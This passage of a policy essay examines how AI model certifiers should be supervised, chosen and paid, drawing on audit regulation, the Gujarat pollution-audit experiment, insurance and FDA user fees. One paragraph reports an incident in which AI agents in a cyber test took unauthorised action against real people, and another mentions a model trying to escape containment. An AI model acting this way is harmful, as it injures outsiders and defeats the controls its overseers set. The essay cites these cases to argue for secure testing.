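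The fall in 2025 could mean that audits improved or that the inspectors became more lenient. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the improvement. It puts the odds of the Big Four's improvement being random at one in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Since the previous inspections, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The article suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the new board removed some of its inspectors' findings after the firms objected, in exchanges that the law keeps secret.

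The PCAOB's inspectors still found faults in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton. They also faulted 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These results show that the PCAOB still finds problems, but they don't rule out that it has become gentler with the largest firms. If the Big Four's audits really are better, fewer of their clients should have to correct their accounts over the next few years.

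An AI supervisor could avoid some of this doubt by publishing results from a random sample chosen in the same way each year. It should also disclose how many of its inspectors' findings its board overturned, and why. By law, the PCAOB may publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but clients may rely on a badly run auditor for a year without knowing it.

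The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the audit firms it inspects or on an annual vote in Congress. For 2026 the levy is $306.0 million and the budget is $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). But the SEC must approve both, and it cut the budget by 9.4 percent and the levy by 18.4 percent. The White House budget office also holds back 5.7 percent of the budget under a law meant to limit federal spending (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). A levy therefore does not make a supervisor independent of politicians. A statute could add some protection by setting a minimum budget linked to the number of certificates issued.

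Staff ties can threaten a supervisor's independence as much as money can. The PCAOB's new chairman worked at EY for 40 years before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). That experience is useful, and there is no evidence that it affected EY's results. Still, an AI supervisor will recruit from the same small group as developers and certifiers, so its own staff should also stay out of decisions about their former employers.

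### Whether victims can sue a certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to around 300,000 women, possibly more. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not inspect the business records or have the implants tested. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

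The courts spent more than a decade on whether the certifiers were liable, and they disagreed. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but had to act on signs that a device might not meet the rules. It left liability to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim that year, then ruled in another case in 2020 that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but one in Paris found it negligent in 2021. European law now requires surprise audits at least every five years. An AI certifier could similarly buy access to a certified model under another name and check that it is the same model the certifier tested.

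The FRONTIER Act would avoid such uncertainty by making licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic losses from the models they assess. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the bill defines by reference to the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. The plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and cannot demand documents until the court has had a chance to dismiss the case. A company ruined by a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even for wilful misconduct, and the family of someone killed could not sue if the IVO had only been careless, for example by skipping half its tests.

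Supporters of immunity can argue that nobody would enter the business without it. A nonprofit with 35 employees can't risk a claim for billions of dollars, and insurers may refuse to cover it. Certifiers that feared lawsuits might also refuse certificates to good models. Against immunity, Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. The law shielded the agencies from liability for errors in their ratings, and nobody formally supervised them before the 2008 financial crisis.

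Certifiers, like developers, cannot lose more in a lawsuit than they own. Suppose a certifier worth $100 million could lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points by spending an extra $1 million on tests. It would save only $10,000 in expected damages. But if the same $1 million would lower the chance of a $50 million accident by three percentage points, the certifier would save $1.5 million, so it would pay for the tests. Lawsuits therefore encourage care mainly over harms that a certifier could afford to pay for. For larger harms, the main incentive has to come from the supervisor's checks and the threat of losing the licence.

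This makes some immunity for catastrophic losses reasonable, but the FRONTIER Act gives too much. It covers incidents with as few as 51 serious injuries, for which an insured certifier could pay a useful part of the damages. Lawsuits also uncover documents that a friendly supervisor might never request. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors only if they follow established best practice, and without leaving a gap in liability. A law could do this by protecting certifiers that followed their approved method from claims over honest mistakes. A grossly negligent certifier would be liable up to the limit of a compulsory insurance policy, and one that falsified a test or hid a conflict of interest would have no protection.

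## Who chooses the certifier and how the money reaches it

A supervisor will catch some lenient certifiers, but its job is much easier if certifiers don't profit from leniency. Whether they do depends on who pays for certification, who chooses the certifier and who sets its fee. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one when they say that "the developer pays". A law can make developers pay the whole cost and still have a regulator choose the certifier and set its fee. The argument that developers should pay because they create the risk doesn't justify letting them choose the certifier.

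### Why a fixed fee can still reward leniency

Suppose there are two certifiers, Ash and Birch. Both charge $5 million per model, in advance, and keep the money whatever they find. Half of all models have a serious fault. Ash finds it 80 percent of the time and Birch 40 percent, so Ash refuses to certify 40 percent of models and Birch 20 percent. If a refusal delays a release by two months and costs the developer $600 million, the expected cost of refusals is $240 million per model with Ash and $120 million with Birch. Choosing Birch therefore saves the developer an average of $120 million per model, or 24 times the fee.

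Nobody in this example has taken a bribe, and Birch's staff may sincerely believe that their tests are good enough. But Ash will lose clients to Birch, and Ash's managers will work out why.

Suppose one developer brings Ash three models a year and Ash makes a profit of $1 million on each. Over five years that client is worth $15 million. If refusing a model makes the client a third more likely to leave (say 40 percent instead of 7), the refusal costs Ash about $5 million in expected profit, five times what it earned on the certificate. The threat of losing its licence pulls the other way. If the licence is worth $30 million, the supervisor would have to catch more than one in six wrongly passed models to outweigh the temptation. A supervisor that retested a quarter of all models and found 70 percent of the faults would catch 17.5 percent, which is barely enough, and only if it revoked the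 licence every time. (The sum leaves out the conscience of Ash's staff, which may count for more than any of this.)

A developer that controls the certifier's fee can limit how much testing is done, even if the certifier is honest. If it bargains the fee down to the price of 1,000 hours' work, it will not get 4,000 hours of testing. A developer that pays the fee but has no control over it can still cause trouble by paying late, so the law should require payment before testing starts.

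The FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, deals with a small part of this problem by banning payment that depends on an audit's results. The ban rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, because the bill lets it choose each time and sets no minimum term. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs could include the same ban, and perhaps limit dismissals too. The drafters seem to have expected threats to the IVOs' independence, since the Government Accountability Office would report on them every year and recommend changes.

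Brundage and colleagues think that making an auditor's pay independent of its findings "alone is not sufficient", because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. Instead, the companies in the White House accord are hiring their own auditors by 31 December.

One partial remedy is to limit how much of a certifier's income may come from one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. If eight developers paid equal fees and certifiers did no other work, a certifier would need at least seven of the developers as clients to stay below 15 percent, so only one certifier could comply. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, but a limit high enough to be workable would leave most of the dependence in place.

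### Credit ratings and Enron

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict. An agency grades how likely the issuer of a bond is to repay it, and investors rely on the grade, but the issuer usually pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers shopped around for the agency that would give their securities the best grade.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies of how issuer payment affects credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, a pattern that differences in the agencies' methods would not easily explain. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundled debts. The team that monitored existing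 ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront. This reform resembles the FRONTIER Act's clause because it made the fee depend less on the rating but still let issuers choose the agency.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned slightly more from the company for other services than for the audit. A client can punish its auditor by buying less consulting from it, which few people notice, whereas dismissing the auditor attracts attention. Congress later banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. This closed off much of that route, though Enron could have rewarded Andersen through the audit fee alone.

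Enron's payments came to less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 15 percent limit would not have restricted them. The partners who handled the account had far more to lose than the firm did. A rule for AI certifiers should therefore cover individuals too, for example by banning bonuses for keeping a client. One scandal cannot prove that the fees caused the bad audits, since auditors also miss fraud through incompetence.

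### Five routes for the money

| Route | Path of the money | Who chooses the certifier | Who can dismiss it | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires directly | Developer to certifier, at a negotiated price | Developer | Developer | Repeat work rewards leniency, and bargaining cuts the testing |
| Licensed list, fixed price | Developer to certifier, at the regulator's price | Developer | Developer, by picking another next time | Repeat work still rewards leniency |
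| Regulator assigns | Developer to regulator, then to certifier at a set price | Regulator | Regulator | The certifier may try to please the regulator |
| Levy and common pool | All developers to a fund, then to certifiers | Whoever the law names, usually the regulator or the fund | The same body | Whoever controls the fund's budget can starve it |
| Insurer hires | Developer to insurer as a premium, then to certifier | Insurer | Insurer; the developer can also change insurer | The insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay |

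A licensed list with a fixed price guarantees that the certifier can afford to do the work, but it could make matters worse. Certifiers that cannot compete on price have to compete on something else, which might be speed, skill, or an easy pass.

A levy determines where the money comes from but not who chooses the certifier. If each developer could spend its share of the pool on any certifier it liked, Birch would still win the business, so the pool helps only if someone other than the developer chooses. The pool also needs protection from politicians, who can restrict a fund even after developers have paid into it, as the SEC did when it cut the audit regulator's levy and budget.

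If the regulator assigns the certifier, the developer loses its main way of influencing certification, but the government gains one. An administration that wanted a model released or blocked could pick a certifier likely to go along. Drawing the certifier by lot from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest would prevent most of this. So would a fixed term during which the regulator could dismiss the certifier only for a stated cause, with a right of appeal. Developers should be able to object to a certifier that works for a rival or has poor security. The number of objections they can make without giving reasons should be limited, because a developer could otherwise choose its certifier from a list of four by objecting to the other three.

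Brundage and colleagues also list business customers in sectors such as health care as possible payers. These customers want to know whether a model works safely for them, but they have much less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help a stranger make a pathogen.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on ways to choose and pay a certifier comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to commission an outside audit every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the regulator.

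Under the old system, the plant hired and paid its auditor and could dismiss it after a year, as the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* explains. The written rules were otherwise strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

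Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 plants under the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
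- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

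Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants that were under the old rules, so the researchers could see how accurate the auditors' reports were in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges' repeat checks found 59 percent of plants above it. Auditors reported 73 percent of their particle readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

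The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The International Growth Centre describes the new reports as statistically equal to the truth, which is roughly right for the average reading. But some cheating seems to have continued, since auditors under the new rules still put 39 percent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

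About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The likely reason is that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so accurate reports mattered most to the dirtiest plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of those less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules raised their group's average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

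The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else might have caused the jump. They had good reasons to expect the parts to work poorly alone. An auditor with higher pay and no repeat checks could keep the extra money without doing more careful work. An auditor that faced checks but still needed plants to rehire it would still profit from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned at a price below cost could not afford to take the measurements. A legislature that copied only the random assignment could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would work.

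The experiment convinced the regulator, which adopted random assignment, a set fee and repeat checks in its revised scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. It is less clear whether the gains last. The experiment covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

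### Adapting the Gujarat rules to AI

An AI regulator could copy most of this package, but not the accuracy bonus unchanged. Two technicians measuring the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two good certifiers may reasonably disagree about a model. A bonus for agreeing with a second certifier would therefore penalize a team that found something nobody else had thought to look for. It would be better to reward certifiers for finding faults that the supervisor had planted or that later tests confirmed. The regulator could also assign more of the next year's models to the certifiers with the best records, which would restore some competition without letting developers decide who wins.

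Assignments should also last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complex work, where an auditor has to learn a client's affairs before it can be very useful. Three years might suit AI, since a certifier needs months to understand a developer's systems. Long contact also makes people sympathetic to their clients, but changing the lead evaluator halfway through would reduce this problem a little.

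Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in Gujarat in each year of the experiment. With only four AI certifiers, a developer would know that it was likely to be assigned each of them again, and could treat them with that in mind. Random assignment therefore gives weaker protection in a small market, and the regulator would need the repeat checks even more.

The plants under the new rules also got their audits free, because the researchers had raised the money for the pool. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how companies behave when they must pay for an auditor they did not choose. Such companies would probably complain more, but they would have no more power over the auditor's report.

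### Letting an insurer hire the certifier

All of these designs need a regulator able to recognise bad work. In an essay for the newsletter AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes relying on insurers' financial incentives instead. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess the models themselves or hire specialists to do it. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged a dangerous developer too little, and would lose the client if it overcharged a safe one. The insurer could also refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a fault.

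UL once answered to fire insurers and now takes its fees from manufacturers. Weil argues that its testing is still rigorous because the people who buy a product are usually the people it might hurt. That protection is weak in AI, where many of the potential victims are bystanders. Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum insurance coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims, and it could do both without knowing whether a model is safe.

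The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, so it could still shop for leniency, but a lenient insurer would have to pay for its mistakes, up to the policy's limit. Suppose that limit is $10 billion. If better tests would make a $2 billion accident one percentage point less likely, they would save the insurer $20 million on average, so it would pay for a $5 million certification. If they would make a $5 trillion disaster 0.1 percentage points less likely, they would save the insurer only $10 million on average, although the public would gain $5 billion. A developer worth $500 billion already has 50 times as much to lose from such a disaster as its insurer.

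Insurance can also make a developer careless about smaller accidents, because the insurer pays for them. Weil would therefore have the developer pay part of each loss.

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests in a standard framework for insurability: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and whether insurers can find out what their clients are doing.

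Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any history of satellite losses, and priced nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They could price AI from training compute, test results and the way a developer releases its models, and charge more where the evidence was thin. Developers would then save money by making their models easier to inspect. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that an insurer can attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a reactor. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The government's estimate of one in 20,000 did not. (Trout works for a start-up in the AI insurance business.)

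The nuclear record is impressive, but reactors change slowly, and Trout concedes that the speed of change in AI is a worry. If insurers fall back on crude measures such as a company's size, premiums will discourage developers from taking risks on a large scale, but a careful developer will pay as much as a careless one. Such premiums would still be useful, but they would not replace certification.

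Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could pay for an AI disaster of that size. Weil accepts this and limits the plan to losses that private capital can cover. For larger losses, all frontier developers could share liability for damage caused by any one of them, much as American nuclear operators all contribute after an accident at one reactor. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this might lead developers to monitor each other and set up mutual insurers (nonprofits owned by their policyholders), as many of the largest US law firms have done. Trout also favours a mutual. A mutual of eight developers would know the technology well, but its members would be judging each other's models and might all prefer a lenient standard.

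Public money and capital markets could extend the cover further. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers above a compute threshold a risk-based fee for each training run. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up collateral in advance and earn regular payments from the developer unless a defined disaster occurs. The collateral is there even if the developer goes bankrupt. All of these schemes still limit how much they pay. The American backstop for terrorism insurance, which Weil offers as a model, limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, which would cover 2 percent of a $5 trillion loss.

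Weil's best reply is that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of loss. Stronger containment might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, and it would also matter if a far more capable model tried to escape. This argument works well for cyberattacks and loss of control, where small incidents are frequent enough to cost insurers money, but badly for biological weapons. A filter that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen prevents hardly any ordinary claims, so an insurer has little financial reason to test it.

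Many insurers are trying to cover less AI risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, CSIS reports. Specialist insurers offer AI cover, but their limits stop at $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act.

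Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, and insurers may be excluding AI from general policies in order to sell separate ones, as they did with cyber insurance. That market took about 20 years to mature. Weil argues that developers have little reason to buy cover for losses that would bankrupt them anyway, so a legal requirement would create the missing demand. But if no insurer offered the required cover, the requirement would ban new models. Weil regards an unaffordable premium as a sign that a developer should change course. That is fair if the premium reflects danger, but it may only reflect the insurer's ignorance. Trout suggests that, as a last resort, the government could more or less force insurers to offer cover through a joint company, like the one that insures American nuclear plants.

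A large developer might avoid outside scrutiny by insuring itself through a subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for some risks, so the law would have to exclude such policies. Insurers also want to pay fewer claims, which they can sometimes do without preventing accidents. Trout notes that after some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, which would give lawyers less reason to suppress such findings.

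Insurance therefore works better as an addition to certification than as a substitute for it. CSIS itself wants governments to license IVOs because insurers cannot see inside the companies they cover. A regulator could assign the certifier, require the developer to carry whatever cover the market can supply, and give the insurer the full certification report. The insurer could pay for more tests if it doubted the result. If the insurer refused to cover a newly certified model, or wanted a far higher premium than for similar models, the regulator would have good reason to review the certificate.

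## Setting the fee

If the fee is too low, certifiers will cut their tests short. If it is too high, some small developers will stop building covered models or ignore the rule. The legislature therefore needs to know roughly what certification costs before it decides how to divide the cost.

### What the fee has to cover

Staff are the easiest cost to estimate. In a 2026 costing of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, the think tank IFP estimated that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads. For someone who spends 1,600 hours a year on certification, that comes to about $220 an hour. A tester on METR's top salary of $503,000 would cost about $570 an hour on the same basis. A rate of $300 an hour would roughly pay for a team with one tester on METR's top salary for every three at IFP's figure.

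Computing is harder to price. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) surveys published costs. One run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, cost up to $2,829. A full run of PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 research papers, cost about $9,500. Testing nine models once on each of nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and running everything eight times to see how reliable the models are would cost about $320,000.

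A certifier would probably need to spend much more than this, because a model given little computing can look weaker than it is. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports what happened when the institute raised its limit per cybersecurity task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The tasks that the best models could usually finish went from those that take a skilled person about two hours to those that take about 14. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a 50-million-token attempt costs $500, so $1 million would pay for eight attempts at each of 250 tasks. If each attempt took a billion tokens, as one recent model used on a single hard software test, the same money would pay for only 100 attempts.

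Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, but certifiers have to test the newest models while they are still expensive to run. A talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. Shortening the tests saves less than it used to. Researchers have cut some question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size without changing how models rank, but Hugging Face reports savings of only two to three and a half times for tests of AI agents.

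A developer could supply the computing power for the tests itself instead of paying market prices for it. The certifier should still decide how much the tests need, because the developer could weaken them by supplying too little.

Human comparison studies show whether a model helps people do something they could not do alone. METR compared AI models with the people who compete to speed up the training of a small language model. It valued the experts' time at $150 an hour and let the models spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In an earlier METR test of AI research skills, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which at the same rate is as much as $85,000 of their time. Studying whether a model helps novices grow a virus would cost more, because the novices would need weeks in a supervised laboratory. But certifiers can reuse the results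 from people working without AI when they test the next model.

The fee should also cover secure facilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, AISI found that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters. A certifier needs isolated networks and people to watch them, and most of that cost stays the same whether the certifier tests five models or 20.

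Developing new tests may cost more than running them. IFP's budget for CAISI includes $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to pay for research into deeper audits. This seems fair, because the public and future developers will benefit too.

The last item is supervision of the certifiers. In the example below, adding 10 percent to the cost of certification would pay for about 21 people at IFP's figure.

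### Pricing the example

The illustrative workload is 24 full certifications and 48 recertifications a year. A full certification takes 4,000 hours at $300 an hour and $1 million of computing, so it costs $2.2 million. A recertification takes 800 hours at the same rate and $200,000 of computing, so it costs $440,000. The total is $73.9 million a year, or $81.3 million with supervision.

Each of the eight developers, with three models and six recertifications, would pay about $10.2 million a year. The last two columns of the table compare three years of fees with the AI spending at which a developer can become "large" or "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

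| Case | Full certification | Recertification | Yearly total with supervision | Per developer | Share of $1 billion | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $2.2 million | $440,000 | $81.3 million | $10.2 million | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Hours double | $3.4 million | $680,000 | $125.7 million | $15.7 million | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Computing doubles | $3.2 million | $640,000 | $118.3 million | $14.8 million | 4.4% | 0.4% |
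| Both double | $4.4 million | $880,000 | $162.6 million | $20.3 million | 6.1% | 0.6% |

The base case is close to the $84 million a year that IFP thinks CAISI needs for all its work (CAISI has about $15 million). But the base case allows 83 cents for computing for every dollar spent on staff and overheads, while IFP's budget allows about eight cents. AISI's results suggest that IFP's computing figure is too low for thorough tests of the best models, and that the base case's figure could be too low as well. If computing cost ten times as much as in the base case, the total would be $414 million, and each developer would pay about $52 million.

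The base case also assumes that certifiers are never idle. Keeping 118 staff instead of 84, to avoid long queues, would add $16.3 million before supervision and raise the bill to about $12.4 million per developer. The spare staff could build tests between certifications, so the extra money would also pay for some test development.

### What each formula encourages

The differences between fee formulas are easiest to see with developers of different sizes. Suppose the smallest of the eight spends $1 billion on AI over three years and certifies one model a year, with two recertifications. The largest spends $60 billion. It and the other six each have the usual three models and six recertifications. Together the eight spend $100 billion a year, and certification and its supervision cost $74.5 million in total.

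| Formula | Smallest pays per year | Largest pays per year | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat yearly fee | $9.3 million | $9.3 million | Many releases, because another certificate costs nothing |
| Fee per model | $3.4 million | $10.2 million | Fewer and larger releases |
| Hourly charge plus computing | $3.4 million, if its model takes the average time | $10.2 million, on the same assumption | Models that are easy to inspect, but also pressure to stop testing |
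| Share of AI spending | $0.25 million | $14.9 million | Moving costs out of the "AI" column |
| Mix: fee per model, with supervision charged by spending | $3.1 million | $10.6 million | Mostly the same as a fee per model |

A fee per model, with a smaller one for each recertification, is predictable. It would hardly affect the timing of flagship releases. A recertification costs $484,000 including supervision, and a model with an income of $300 million a month earns that in about 70 minutes. But for a minor model that earns $500,000 a month, the fee is nearly a month's income, so its developer might save up several changes for one release or withdraw the model. If one of those changes repairs a safeguard, the delay is dangerous. Recertification after a safety repair should therefore be free to the developer, with all developers sharing the cost.

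If certifiers charge by the hour, developers save money by keeping good records and answering questions quickly, but certifiers earn more by working slowly. With a fixed price, certifiers keep more of the fee by doing less work. The regulator could set a fixed price based on the average hours that recent certifications took, require a minimum amount of testing, and let certifiers bill for extra hours only when the developer caused them.

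A fee based on revenue would charge Google for its advertising business and charge a laboratory with no sales nothing, however dangerous its model. AI spending is a better measure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending. That makes sense for deciding which developers are large, but if the fee used the same definition, developers would pay more when they spent more on security and evaluation. At a rate of about 0.07 percent, the effect would be small, and excluding safety spending would lead to disputes over what counts as safety.

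A larger problem with charging by spending alone is that a developer whose model takes twice as long to test pays no more. The mix in the last row avoids this by charging each developer for the work its own models cause and dividing the cost of supervision among developers in proportion to their spending. The shared part could also cover new tests, spare staff and secure facilities.

### Whether fees protect incumbents

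A large company can bear a fixed cost more easily than a small one can. The conservative newsletter amuse on X argued in September 2026 that a company with $5 billion in revenue can wait for an assessor and hire compliance staff, but that a laboratory of a dozen engineers can't, even if it is better at training models. The newsletter acknowledged that the FRONTIER Act imposes its heaviest duty only on the largest developers.

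The example partly supports this objection. The same fees are ten times as large a share of AI spending for a developer that spends $1 billion over three years as for one that spends $10 billion. But the smaller developer would be unlikely to release three covered models a year. With one model and two recertifications, it would pay about 1 percent of its AI spending, or 2 percent if hours and computing both doubled. An investor would notice this but would be unlikely to abandon the company over it. If computing cost ten times as much, the share would be about 5 percent, which might well deter a new competitor.

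Waiting would probably hurt a small developer more than paying the fee. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years spends about $6.4 million a week. If it has to wait a week for a certifier before it can sell anything, it spends more in that week than it pays for certification in a year. Some of that money would still go on useful research, but a start-up with a single product may have no other income. A large company that loses $70 million for each week of delay would pay several times the normal fee to be tested first, so certifiers should not be allowed to sell places in the queue. The newsletter also suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another, which would cost little and help small companies most.

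A cap could deal with the remaining unfairness. If no developer paid more than 1 percent of its AI spending, the smallest would pay at most $3.3 million a year. Even if it certified three models, others would have to cover only $6.8 million of its fees, or less than $1 million for each of the other seven developers. Those developers might reasonably object to subsidising a rival. Taxpayers have a better reason to pay, because they benefit from competition.

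The start-ups that a certification fee would hurt most may not need a certificate at all. But a screening that takes 100 hours would cost $30,000 in staff time, and a small company could pay that just to learn that its model is exempt. Free screening for 100 models a year would cost $3 million plus computing. This would be a cheap way to address the objection that fees burden start-ups, and it would also give developers less reason to hide models from the regulator.

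Universities and other non-profit developers need public money to pay for certification. A laboratory that trained a model on protein sequences might need only the biological tests, at a cost of perhaps $400,000, but few research grants could cover that. Testing ten such models a year would cost the public $4 million. Non-profit status should not be enough to qualify, because a non-profit can control a very rich company. To qualify, a developer and its affiliates should also have to spend less in total than a limit set by law, so that a large developer can't avoid the fee by putting its models in a small subsidiary. Reduced fees and waivers should never mean less testing, because a pathogen made with the help of a university's model is just as dangerous.

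### Drug application fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. An application that doesn't need clinical data costs half as much. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application.

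A small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. The FDA can also grant a waiver to protect public health, or when an applicant's limited resources would make the fee a significant barrier to innovation. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt from the application fee. A company can usually resubmit a failed application without paying again, and the FDA refunds 75 percent of the fee if it refuses to accept an application for review. An AI regulator could copy most of these rules, but it would need to limit free resubmissions, or developers would have little reason to get a model ready before applying.

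The FDA agreed to meet deadlines in return for the money. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the average review at more than 29 months in 1992. The median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. The Chamber, which represents businesses, calls this a direct result of the fee programme. More reviewers surely helped, but taxpayers could have paid for them too. The fees may have mattered mainly because they came with deadlines and gave the FDA a reliable income.

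Deadlines can also put pressure on reviewers. A reviewer who has doubts as the deadline approaches must refuse the drug, approve it anyway or miss the deadline. A draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let the FDA extend a deadline once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

Critics think the FDA has become too dependent on the companies it regulates. User fees provide about half of its budget, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. Samson's *How the FDA Became Dependent on the Industry It Regulates* puts the share at 65 to 66 percent for drug review alone. Samson's main example is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 although its outside advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. But that case doesn't show the fees were to blame, since patients and politicians also press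 the FDA to approve drugs.

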